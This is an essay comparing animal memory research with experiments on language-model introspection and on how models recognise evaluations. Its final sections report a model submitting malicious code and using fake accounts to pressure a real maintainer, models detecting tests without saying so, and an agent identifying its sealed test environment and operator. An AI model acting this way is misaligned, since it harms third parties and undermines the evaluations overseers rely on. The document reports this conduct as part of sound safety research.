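A better test would use a question about something that is no longer true. Suppose an animal sees food in one place and then watches someone move it to another. An animal with only a model of the present would know where the food is but not where it used to be. If it could answer an unexpected question about the old place, we would have to assume that its model keeps outdated entries along with the current ones, and it would then be hard to say how keeping them differs from remembering the past.

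Brain recordings may also help. Boyle and Brown describe work on chickadees, small birds that hide food. Each time a chickadee hid something, its hippocampus produced a distinctive pattern of activity. The pattern returned shortly before the bird retrieved the food, but not when the bird merely visited the place. This suggests a memory of the hiding and not just of the location, though it doesn't show that the bird thinks of the hiding as a past event.

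### Known but not remembered

A related suggestion is that animals know what happened without remembering it. Boyle and Brown find this rather vague, and point out that influential accounts of semantic memory make it look as demanding as episodic memory. *Kinds of Semantic Memory Across Kinds of Mind* (2026) distinguishes seven things that researchers call semantic memory, including generalising over many experiences, storing the meanings of words, and organising information with the help of language. A dolphin that learns from one exchange that a certain person has the ball is not doing any of these three things, so calling its memory semantic explains very little.

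A correct answer leaves open the possibility that the animal learned a useful fact from a single event but has no memory of the event itself. One way to test this is to ask about two details of the same event and look for a link between the answers, which a single question cannot reveal. The pigeons in Toronto showed no such link.

### A different kind of memory

Others accept that animals remember events but deny that this is episodic memory. Boyle and Brown discuss two versions of this view. Keven argues that human episodic memories are structured like stories, with causes and a sequence, and that animals cannot represent this structure. Mahr and Csibra argue that animals lack the feeling of remembering, which lets people recognise a memory as a memory.

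Boyle and Brown reply that people sometimes have vivid, snapshot-like memories with no story and no such feeling, and that most researchers would still call these episodic. They also compare memory to the heart. Fish hearts have two chambers, amphibian hearts three and bird hearts four, but all are hearts. Likewise, rats and humans might have different versions of episodic memory.

The comparison with hearts shows that two things can differ without differing in kind. Boyle and Brown acknowledge that it doesn't establish which differences would be large enough to count as differences in kind, and they leave that problem open. Biologists at least agree on what a heart does, whereas the purpose of episodic memory is disputed.

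Experiments can still test these claims. The rats' memory for the order of smells counts somewhat against Keven's claim, though order is only part of a story and doesn't establish causes. Monkeys' tendency to decline a test when they have forgotten the answer counts somewhat against Mahr and Csibra's, but the monkeys may detect only whether a memory is present. A more direct test would let an animal decline an unexpected question. An animal that tended to decline when it would have been wrong would show some knowledge of its own incidental memories.

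### Doubts based on planning

Thomas Suddendorf and others argue that the point of remembering events is to help plan for the future. If so, an animal that cannot plan probably does not have episodic memory. There is some support for this link in humans. Davies and Clayton report that Clive Wearing can neither remember his past nor imagine his future, and that remembering and imagining produce similar brain activity.

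Researchers also disagree about whether animals plan. Sceptics claim that animals cannot act for a need they don't feel yet. In 2007, Raby and colleagues tested this with scrub jays, which learned that they would get peanuts for breakfast in one compartment and kibble in another. When the jays could hide food in the evening, they put more kibble in the peanut compartment and more peanuts in the kibble compartment, as if they wanted a varied breakfast. But a bird that prefers to have both foods in each place would do the same without thinking about the morning.

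Davies and Clayton note that Canada jays did not plan in a similar test, and that some other findings on planning have failed to replicate. They give more weight to an experiment in which New Caledonian crows chose actions that suited different future situations. Clayton and Suddendorf, who disagree about animals' abilities, helped design it together and registered the study plan in advance.

Boyle and Brown question the link. Episodic memory might have several functions, or none if it is a by-product of something else. Its function could also differ between species. Electric eels, for example, stun prey with an ability that evolved from one that other fish use to sense their surroundings and communicate.

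Given these replies, a failure to plan would not prove that an animal lacks episodic memory. Some of the best evidence for planning comes from crows and jays, while the strongest results on unexpected questions come from rats, for which the *Toolbox* review finds no convincing planning studies. Until researchers test both abilities thoroughly in the same species, we can't learn much from planning about what a rat's correct answer means.

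### Preparation outside the laboratory

A correct answer to an unexpected question rules out only training for that question. The animal may still have learned earlier in life to notice certain things, as the performing dolphins probably had, and its species may have evolved to remember them. Davies and Clayton note that most evidence from birds and rodents involves finding food, and that black-capped chickadees passed a what-where-when test based on hiding food but did not remember the "when" in a less natural setting.

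A memory can still be genuine if learning or evolution prepared the animal to form it. Davies and Clayton point out that people also spend their lives learning what to pay attention to, and human memory evolved too. A jay still remembers a cup even if it does so because its ancestors had to remember where they hid food.

An evolved tendency to remember certain things affects what one can conclude from a correct answer. A bird might have a special memory for food and little memory for anything else, whereas people can remember almost any kind of event. A jay may also have no plan to use the location of a worm, but if its species has evolved to store such locations, the location isn't an incidental detail. Asking about something with no natural value, such as the colour of the experimenter's gloves, would be a better test of general memory.

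Davies and Clayton recommend giving the same species several different kinds of test, arguing that if an animal passes them all, it is unlikely that every test has failed in the same way. This argument is good when the tests have different weaknesses but less helpful when they share one. For example, an animal could pass many different tests by using a fact it learned from a single event, and adding another test of the same sort would not make that explanation less likely.

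### Remembering an act as one's own

An animal may correctly answer a question about its own act without thinking about itself. *Synthesizing the temporal self* cites William James, who wrote in 1892 that a person who remembers something must date it in "my past" and not just in the past. Most research on animals leaves aside whether they experience memories as their own. Crystal acknowledges that his work on rats, which concerns only the contents of memory, does not address the role of the self.

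Sato's rats could have chosen correctly by remembering only that a certain lever had gone down. A feeling of reliving the act wouldn't settle the matter by itself. *Beyond the episodic–semantic continuum* explains that referring to oneself and reliving the past can each occur without the other. For example, people know where they were born but can't relive their birth.

Crystal and his colleagues came closer to testing this in 2013 with an experiment on source memory, which is memory of how one learned something. The *Toolbox* review describes how rats found chocolate in one arm of a maze, either by running there themselves or because an experimenter placed them next to it. When they returned four minutes later, the arm had more chocolate only if they had run there themselves. They revisited the arm more often in that case, and in later experiments they still did so after seven days.

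The rats might have decided during the first visit whether the place was worth remembering, which would be a planned action. So in 2014 Crystal and Alford used two chocolate sites, one that the rat had run to and one where the experimenter had placed the rat. Whether chocolate was present at the start of the second visit indicated which site would have more. The rats could no longer decide in advance which site to remember, but they still chose well.

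These rats remembered whether they had moved or had been carried. That memory is closer to knowing "I did it" than a memory of a lever is. But running down a corridor feels different from being held in someone's hands, and a rat could remember that difference without any idea of itself. The rats had also been trained extensively with the question.

A surprise test could compare two acts that look alike. A rat could press one lever while a second rat, visible behind a screen, presses the other. If the coloured lights then came on unexpectedly, remembering that a lever had gone down would not be enough, because both had. The rat would have to tell its own press from its neighbour's, which it could do by remembering which press it had felt in its paws. People may often tell their own acts from other people's in a similar way.

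## Choosing a question that an AI system's training could not have answered

Unlike a rat at the start of its training, a large language model has already encountered many descriptions of memories, moods and intentions, because it learns to write by predicting the next word of existing text. Its developers have usually also trained it in how to talk about itself. It can therefore give a plausible answer to "How did you decide that?" even if the answer has nothing to do with how it decided.

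Rewording the question does little to solve this, because a model that has read many self-descriptions can produce another one for an unfamiliar question. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, calls such models "almost preternaturally ill-suited to trustworthy self reports" because they remember a vast amount of human writing and learn to give plausible and pleasing responses.

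A correct answer isn't enough to show self-knowledge. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that accurately describes itself as a "transformer-based language model", but may do so only because its developers trained it to.

The question should therefore be about a fact that is true of this particular model, that the experimenter can check, and that no text contains, so that training could not have supplied the answer. A rat's last lever press easily meets these conditions, but an equivalent for a language model is hard to find.

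### What makes a fact private

People usually know whether they are hungry without looking for signs of it, but others have to rely on those signs. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses this example to explain what philosophers call privileged access. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes a practical version for AI, under which a model introspects if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same or less computation. Testing this requires an outsider, usually a second model with the same evidence as the first.

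Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. A model that correctly judges its own temperature is probably using evidence that anyone could see, even though it seems to be reporting something internal. Another model can infer the temperature from the prompt and the text, and the model that wrote the text does no better.

Even a fact that researchers take from inside a model may not be private. Li Ji-An and colleagues recorded a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, while it read short descriptions of good and bad acts. They used the activations to sort the descriptions into two groups, showed the model some examples with their group labels, and found that it could sort new descriptions correctly. They took this as evidence that the model could monitor its own activations.

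Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, repeated the experiment and found that simple classifiers with access only to the words did at least as well as the model, so the answers could be predicted without access to its internal activations. When they shuffled the original labels so that the groups were unrelated to the meaning of the descriptions, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common group.

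### Training a behaviour without describing it

One way to create a private fact is to change the model. *Tell me about yourself* (Betley and colleagues, 2025) did this by fine-tuning models, which means giving them extra training, on examples of a particular behaviour. In one experiment, the model learned to prefer a 50% chance of a large reward to a smaller but certain one. The researchers then asked the model to describe its behaviour, which it had never been asked to do during fine-tuning. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated Betley and colleagues' three experiments with other aims.

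| Trained behaviour | Example of a question | Answers that fitted the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Taking risky gambles | Do you prefer risk or safety? | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | Is the code you write secure? | 85% |
| Getting a person to say "ring" without saying it first | Which of these ten words do you want the user to say? | 66% |
| The same with "spring" | The same | 56% |

This AI experiment is the closest to the pigeon experiment in Kentucky. The models learned to gamble in a phase when nobody asked them about it, just as the pigeons pecked yellow lights without being asked about it. Unlike the pigeons, the models didn't need separate training in how to answer, because training on ordinary text had already enabled them to interpret the question. The researchers could also check the answers, since they had chosen the behaviour.

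The scores count answers rather than separately trained models, so they provide little evidence of how often the method would work with new models. There is better evidence that the models didn't simply claim any trait they were asked about. Bozoukov and colleagues found that they could mostly replace the fine-tuning with a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that they added to the model's activations. When they used the vector for gambling and asked about code, only about a fifth of the answers described the code as insecure. When they used the vector for insecure code and asked about risk, about a tenth of the answers described a taste for risk.

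The experiment lacks a good control for generalisation. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, suggest that a model's pretraining text may already link insecure code with people's reports of writing it. Training on such code would then also make those reports more likely, without the model using any information about itself. Similarly, a model that has learned to gamble may favour the word "risk" whatever the question, much as a dog that has just lain down may be primed to lie down again. The steering vector makes this more plausible, since adding one constant vector is enough to produce the answers.

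Asking the same model what a stranger prefers would be a useful check. If it answered "risk" again, its first answer would be weak evidence of self-knowledge. The word game is somewhat less open to this problem, because the model learned in training to avoid saying the word. But many conversations about weddings and jewellery could make "ring" the obvious choice from a list.

A stronger solution is to choose the behaviour at random. According to Singh and colleagues, Dillon Plunkett and co-authors fine-tuned models to make choices using randomly generated weights for how much each feature of an option should count. Ordinary text could hardly have linked an arbitrary set of weights to a particular self-description, yet the models reported their weights accurately. Lindsey notes that they did so without seeing their own choices. This has the same advantage as asking a pigeon which side it pecked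 when the side had varied at random.

Plunkett's team acknowledged that the models may have been reporting stored knowledge about themselves rather than observing how they decided. Similarly, a person can know they are impatient without noticing any impatience in the moment or remembering a time they lost their temper. The experiment is therefore good evidence of self-knowledge, but not of anything like episodic memory.

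Someone who needs to know what a model has learned may not care about this distinction. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, built a small add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe its hidden behaviour. It detected all seven behaviours they had implanted, including one case of broad misalignment that the training data alone didn't predict. An earlier add-on missed some of the behaviours and consistently reported wrong ones instead. So training can make a model's reports more useful, but it can also produce confident false ones.

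### Comparing a model with an outsider

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested for privileged access by comparing a model's predictions of its own behaviour with another model's predictions of it. They asked each model questions such as "What would be the second character of your response to this prompt?" and then ran the model on the prompt to check its answer. They fine-tuned the first model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and a different model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. Both then predicted what the first model would do with new kinds of prompt.

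Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly only 31.8% of the time, although it was generally the more capable model. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, compared with 36.6% for Llama's predictions of GPT-4o. Giving GPT-4o more examples didn't close the gap, as its accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

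The team then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from another model, with no questions about GPT-4o itself. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%. Like Maki's reversed trials with pigeons, this test separates what the subject does now from what it used to do. A model that had only memorised facts about itself would have kept predicting its old behaviour.

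Animal researchers have rarely been able to compare a subject's self-knowledge with what an outsider could know about it. Hampton had to argue that an onlooker could not have known which tests a monkey should decline, whereas Binder and colleagues could train an onlooker and measure how well it did. But the questions in their experiment were much less unexpected. Although the final prompts were new, the models had been fine-tuned on thirty thousand practice questions, far more training for the test than any rat has had. Before the fine-tuning, the models did about as well as if they had always guessed the most common answer.

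The models also didn't have to remember anything. Binder and colleagues suspect that they computed their answer internally and then read off its second character. This would explain why they failed to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, since a review is too long to work out in one step. They were also no better than other models on a more practical question, whether they would change an answer when challenged or be swayed by a hint. On one such task, Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior correctly 76.5% of the time.

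### Strangers and twins

A dissimilar model may be the wrong comparison in a test of self-knowledge. An identical twin might predict a person's choices better than a stranger could, without any access to that person's mind. Similarly, a model may predict itself well because no other model is as similar to it.

Song and colleagues controlled for this with 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers that started their training. They asked each model questions such as whether a sentence was grammatical, and measured the probability the model assigned to the sentence, which they could read directly from its output. If a model had privileged access to these probabilities, its answers should have matched its own probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model, but they did not. The result was the same when the models chose which word should come next, even in strings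 of random words that had no correct continuation.

This is a demanding control, because the more alike two models are, the less a model's private knowledge of itself could add. Song and colleagues also tested models that had not practised describing themselves, so their result doesn't contradict the finding that models can learn to predict some of their own behaviour. But it makes the gap between Llama and GPT-4o weaker evidence than it seems, because those two models are far from identical.

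Newer comparisons have mixed results. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained two small models to judge claims about their own behaviour, and in each case an outside model did as well as the model itself. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of their answers help predict their behaviour better than explanations from other models that gave the same answer. But those other models all came from different families, so the experiment didn't include a closely related model. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) also reports privileged access in frontier models, though success on one task didn't readily carry over to others. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but not universal or reliable.

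Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked a question closer to what people usually want to know. In nine sets of tests, they measured how often models did things such as lying, breaking rules or giving up a correct answer under pressure, then asked the models to predict these rates. They tested six smaller models and three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), running the frontier models both with and without reasoning. The table shows how well each kind of prediction matched a model's behaviour, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

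| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on AI in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| The model on itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on AI in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
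| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The most damaging comparison for self-reports is with other models, whose answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did. Models seem to have a reasonable theory of how AI assistants behave, probably learned from text about AI assistants, and to use it when asked about themselves. Asking about "you" mainly made the answers more flattering. Working from a description, models estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour to be 15 percentage points lower than those of AI in general.

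The models did not all behave alike. On some tests nearly all of the measurable variation was specific to the model, so there was plenty of private information to report. The frontier models' self-reports were no more accurate than the smaller models', though the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a modest improvement. After accounting for how other models behaved, a model's answers about itself still had a small correlation (0.12) with its behaviour, but Blandfort and Pawar point out that this could come from reading the questions well rather than from self-knowledge.

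These results may differ from the 2024 results because of what the models had to predict. A model can work out its answer to one prompt while it is processing that prompt. But how often it gives in to pressure depends on what it would do in many conversations, which it never processes all at once. Similarly, people can usually say what they are about to order in a restaurant, but have a much poorer idea of how often they interrupt others.

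### Putting a thought into a model

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, created private facts more directly. He found the pattern for a concept such as bread by recording a model's activations after the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average activations for other words. He then told the model that he might inject a thought into it, added the pattern to its activations on some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything.

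The model could not have learned from its training or the prompt which trials had an injection. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. Otherwise, it might have noticed that it was writing about bread, for example, and inferred the injection from that. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best Claude models tested, succeeded about 20% of the time with the most favourable settings. None of the regular models reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection.

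The injection plays the same part as the secret dye in the mirror mark test. To check that the injections didn't simply make the model say yes, Lindsey also asked it unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. The injections didn't increase the number of incorrect "yes" answers.

But the question is hardly unexpected, because the prompt explains the whole procedure. Lindsey also asked Opus 4.1, without this explanation, whether it was experiencing anything unusual. Injecting a concept raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of the 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed the concept.

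In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found an even larger effect of preparation in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. When they gave it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The model's internal activity showed signs of detection even when its answers denied detecting anything. A model may have more information than it reports, like the people who said they had noticed nothing but could often guess where a line had appeared.

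### Something odd, or something inside?

Monkeys may merely be declining odd trials, and tests of AI systems raise a similar worry. Singh and colleagues pointed out that in Lindsey's trials, "someone changed my activations" and "something is unusual" were always true together, so a model could have answered correctly by detecting either one.

Singh and colleagues separated the two by making some trials odd in a different way, putting a sentence such as "You are obsessed with X" in the prompt instead of injecting a concept. Two open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, but they often reported an injected thought on these trials too. Even when "the text was manipulated" was added as a possible answer, the models couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of trial apart. Templer had also given her monkeys a second kind of odd trial, in which the raisins were hidden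 twice, and the monkeys did distinguish it from the first kind.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested 821 concepts on two of the largest open models and reached a related conclusion. Neither model gave a false alarm in trials without an injection. At the best injection point, the larger Qwen model detected 54% of the injections, but it never named the right concept more than 14% of the time. Three-quarters of its wrong answers were "apple". The model seems to have noticed that something had happened and then guessed the concept.

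Their controls also show how much the model's answers depend on the wording of the question. They asked the Qwen model whether another model had received an injected thought, much as the dog researchers said "Farfalla" to test whether any word would get the same response. At many of the injection points, it said yes as often as it did about itself. With one of the settings that worked best, in 29% of trials it also said it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. However, with that setting it said yes more often to the question about its own injected thoughts than to any of these control questions, so some of the signal remains after accounting for the controls.

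Pearson-Vogel and colleagues argue that models detect more than a disturbance, because their model could partly tell which of nine concepts they had injected. Lederman and Mahowald reply that injecting a concept makes the model more likely to output its name, whether or not the model has recognised the concept. This is the same problem as priming in the dogs.

Zentall's team dealt with a similar difficulty by asking pigeons where they had pecked instead of whether they had. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) similarly varies the position of the injection and tests whether the position the model reports changes with it. A general sense that something is odd would not be enough to identify the position. The study does not rule out that the model first detects an anomaly and then locates it, but even then the model would be reporting something more specific about its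 own activity.

Failures also need a control, because a model that misses every injection might be unable to introspect, or the injections might be too weak to matter. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) checks its method on a model that other researchers had trained to detect injections. The method picked up this ability very clearly, which makes a failure by a model without that training easier to interpret. The equivalent control in animal research would require a rat already known to have episodic memory.

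### "Did you mean to say that?"

In his most interesting experiment for the comparison with animals, Lindsey asked a model what word came to mind when it read a sentence, but wrote an unrelated word, such as "bread", into its reply. Without mentioning injected thoughts, he then asked whether it had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Models usually called it an accident.

In some trials, he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations from before the reply. Opus 4.1 then became more likely to say that it had meant the word, and sometimes invented a reason for it. Injecting a different word, or injecting "bread" after the reply, didn't have this effect. The answer therefore depended on the model's activity before the word appeared, not just on the text.

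This is quite similar to asking a pigeon whether it has just pecked. The model is asked, without warning, about something it has apparently already done. The two extra injections serve the same purpose as controls in a good animal study, because they show that neither a general disturbance nor injecting the concept at the time of the question is enough.

The experiment shows this by fooling the model, since Lindsey had written the word in every case. A model that relies on traces of its earlier activity can still be wrong about what it did. It might also be judging only whether the word fits those traces, which is more like familiarity than recollection. The question also comes very soon after the act, while the whole conversation is still available to the model.

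### Letting a model pass a question on

Ackerman avoided self-descriptions by adapting the tests in which monkeys could decline a question. In his Delegate Game, a model saw a difficult question and could either answer it or pass it to a teammate whose record it had seen. The aim was to get as many correct answers as possible for the team. As with the monkeys, the test was whether the model declined the questions it would get wrong. Ackerman knew which ones these were likely to be because he had already asked the model the same questions separately.

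A model could also pass on questions that look hard to anyone, as Templer's monkeys may have done when the raisins were under a back cup. Ackerman therefore used partial correlations to measure how closely a model's choice to keep a question was related to whether it had got that question right before, after removing the influence of the question's topic, its length and, for the scientific questions, how difficult people had found it. For some models, he also removed the influence of their own estimate of how many educated people would know the answer. Many models still tended to keep the questions they had got right before, but the correlation never exceeded 0.3.

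Only one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used the option well enough for the team to beat both the model's own score and the teammate's, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. The models often relied on misleading cues instead. For example, several passed more often on factual questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the newer ones generally did better, so current models may well be more accurate.

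Some of the controls are as good as those with monkeys. For example, models could succeed when they produced only the decision to answer or delegate, which makes response competition less likely, as it was when Hampton's monkeys chose before seeing the possible answers. But the models' question sets have no equivalent of Hampton's trials without a picture. Questions about invented people or places would serve, as there would be nothing to know, but a model might delegate them simply because the names were unfamiliar. Lindsey describes earlier research on a Claude model that appeared to use separate mechanisms to recognise a known name and to retrieve facts about it. A model could use such a recognition signal without knowing what it knows, like a monkey that detects only whether a memory is present.

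In Ackerman's Second Chance Game, the model saw a question from the earlier test and read that its previous answer was wrong, but didn't see that answer. To give a different one, it had to work out what it would have said. A model that only tends toward the same answer will repeat it, so the game works like the proposed command for dogs to do something different.

Models often change their answers when the prompt changes, so changing an answer isn't proof of self-knowledge. To account for this, Ackerman also told the models that their answer had been lost and asked them to choose again. Many changed their answer more often when told it was wrong than when told it was lost, though at best only about half as often as they should have. He also checked whether they were choosing at random, picking implausible options or becoming more erratic. Three OpenAI models, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini,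 passed all of these checks on both sets of multiple-choice questions.

The models had no record of the earlier test, so they were predicting an answer rather than remembering one. The experiment would be different if the model's first answer had depended on something random that it could not work out again, and the experimenter had then hidden that answer but left the model's earlier activations available. To give a different answer, the model would have to use what was left of the original event.

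### Reading a state or working it out

None of these experiments fully separates a model that reads its own state from one that works it out in some other way. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) argues that accurate answers alone often can't distinguish the two, and that researchers also need to find the mechanism behind the answers. Singh and colleagues give the example of a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number gets too large. Its report would be accurate and based on private evidence, but few people would call that introspection.

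In the lidocaine experiment with rats, the drug impaired only the answers to the unexpected question. Researchers could look for a similar effect in a language model, where they can interfere far more precisely because they can record and change any activation. If switching off one component left the model unable to report the random weights that guide its choices, but it still chose by them as before, the report would depend on something more than the behaviour itself. If switching off components always impaired both the report and the choices, the simpler explanation would be that the same tendency produces both.

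## Keeping the question unexpected for an AI system

A question may not surprise a language model even when the model cannot look up the answer, such as the result of a coin flip that researchers used to decide which tendency to train into it. The test, or one like it, may be in the model's training text, or the developers may have trained the model on the behaviour that the test measures. The model may also notice that it is being tested and adjust its answer.

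### When the test is in the training text

Language models can learn about tests of language models, because researchers publish their questions and results, and later models may be trained on this text. A rat has no comparable way to learn about the scented maze from rats that have already been through it.

If the right answers are the same for every model, a later model can just repeat them. It can also learn how a model is expected to behave during a test. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) deliberately used this effect in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They generated about 164,000 documents about an invented company whose models add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are in a test. After training on these documents, a Qwen model began to add the symbol to its own answers when it took a prompt for a test. The team then trained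 it further, partly to stop it discussing this in its reasoning. Even when nothing in the prompt identified it as one of the invented models, the finished model marked 91% of its answers to a standard set of exam questions but only 8% of its answers to real users' prompts.

In the same way, future models could learn from papers what a model writes when it notices an injected thought. The effect would probably be weaker, because a few papers contain far less text than 164,000 documents. But Pearson-Vogel and colleagues greatly changed their model's answers by putting a single document in the prompt.

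A coin flip keeps a model from learning the answer in advance, but the model may still have learned that researchers like to hear about hidden preferences, and so may report one whether or not it has any.

### When developers train the answer

Developers have good reasons to train a model in how to talk about itself. *The AI Welfare Movement's Uncertainty Principle* describes Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models as partly a training manual in ethics. But once developers train a model's statements about its values or nature, those statements are poor evidence of what it would have said without that training.

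Such training may also improve a model's answers without changing its conduct. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model attacked a real software project. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. This was the worst case, but Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

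In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often continued the attack in versions where it said, when they asked it separately, that attacking would harm a real person. They suggest that its alignment training, meant to make a model act as its developers intend, may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. This is a guess, since they had no details of the training, but it would explain how a model could describe good conduct accurately and not follow it.

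### How well models recognise a test

Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of test recognition in 2025. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), they collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and had nine leading models judge which came from tests and which from ordinary use. Each score is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of models carrying out tasks with tools.

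Li and colleagues tested 12 models on newer transcripts, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models.

This skill doesn't seem to depend on self-knowledge. When six models judged one another's transcripts of ordinary use, they rated transcripts from their own model family about as test-like as the others. All six rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts as the most like ordinary use. They were apparently responding to style, which an outsider can also see.

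Asking a model whether a transcript is a test hints that it might be one. Partly for this reason, Li and colleagues chose a measure based on how the model ranks transcripts, since a hint that makes every transcript seem more test-like leaves the ranking unchanged. They accept that the hint might affect ambiguous transcripts more, and they treat their scores as an upper limit on what models notice without being asked.

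Finding out what a model notices without being asked is much harder. Donnelly and colleagues cite AISI's results for two Claude models. When AISI asked them after an interaction, Opus 4.5 recognised tests 12.5% of the time and its successor, Opus 4.6, 45.5%. But Opus 4.5 mentioned a test without being asked in 11.0% of cases, and Opus 4.6 in only 2.3%. A model may therefore have recognised a test even if it doesn't mention it.

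*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports a similar gap in six open models. The models' activations distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance, but at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test prompts showed no sign of awareness that they were tests. In the two models whose earlier versions the researchers could examine, the distinction existed before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning sharpened it. The test prompts also differed from the ordinary ones in topic and style, so the measured distinction may partly reflect those differences rather than recognition of a test.

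### What recognition does to the results

For its October 2026 report, AISI built 100 simulated hacking challenges and ran eight models on them. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. But the newer Claude models also reasoned far more often that they might be in a test of alignment, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't confidently attribute the drop to better alignment.

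OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so the AISI team left it out of its recreation of the July incident. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often mentioned being in a test.

Recognising a test doesn't always change a model's behaviour. Donnelly and colleagues cite one study in which adding or removing a model's reasoning about tests changed how often it acted covertly, and another in which doing so had at most small effects on open models' answers.

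A model's recognition that it is being tested probably undermines tests of self-knowledge less than tests of conduct. A model that recognises an honesty test can pass by being honest only during the test, but in a test of a private fact it still has to get the fact right. Like the pigeons in Toronto, it knows that a question is coming but not which one. Suspicion could still make it deny having any preference or give the answer it thinks the researcher wants. Those reactions would mostly produce wrong answers, so they are more likely to hide self-knowledge than to create a false appearance of it.

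Planning is a more serious problem. If a model expects questions about its own conduct, it can write notes in its reasoning or in a file and answer from them later. Experimenters can look for such notes, which is easier than finding out what a rat has decided to remember.

They also need to avoid details that stand out. Li and colleagues describe how Claude 3 Opus, during a retrieval task in 2024, speculated that someone had inserted a prompt as a joke or to check whether it was paying attention. The surroundings can also reveal that a task is a test. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* describes how an agent inside a sealed-off test environment identified the institute by name despite the initial countermeasures, and worked out who one of its human operators was.

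### Keeping an AI from human talk of consciousness

In their 2017 Scientific American article *Is Anyone Home?*, the philosopher Susan Schneider and her colleague Edwin Turner proposed a more drastic way to prevent preparation. They wanted to test for consciousness, which is much more than self-knowledge, but their reasoning is similar. If a machine has never encountered what people say about consciousness and still discusses the subject sensibly, it can't be copying them.

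*Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness* (Udell and Schwitzgebel, 2020) describes a test in which developers keep a highly capable AI in a "box", with no internet access and very little information about minds or brains. Testers talk to it through a single chat terminal. One sample question is "Could you survive the permanent deletion of your program?" Others would concern ideas such as life after death or swapping bodies. Schneider argues that people grasp these ideas easily because they know from their own experience what it is like to be conscious. An AI without such experience should find them baffling, even if it is fluent about everything else. For example, it might easily understand a film about two people who swap jobs but not one about two people who swap bodies.

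Passing the test is supposed to be enough to show that a system is conscious, because consciousness would be the best explanation of its answers. But a system that fails could still be conscious, since dogs and infants would fail too.

One difficulty is deciding how much to teach the AI. It has to know what "survive" means to understand the question, but a very capable system might work out a good answer from a little knowledge of that kind. Udell and Schwitzgebel assume for the sake of argument that developers can find the right amount. This would be very hard with today's language models, because they learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and people describe what things feel like in novels, letters and restaurant reviews. Deleting every passage that contains the word "consciousness" would leave most of these descriptions.

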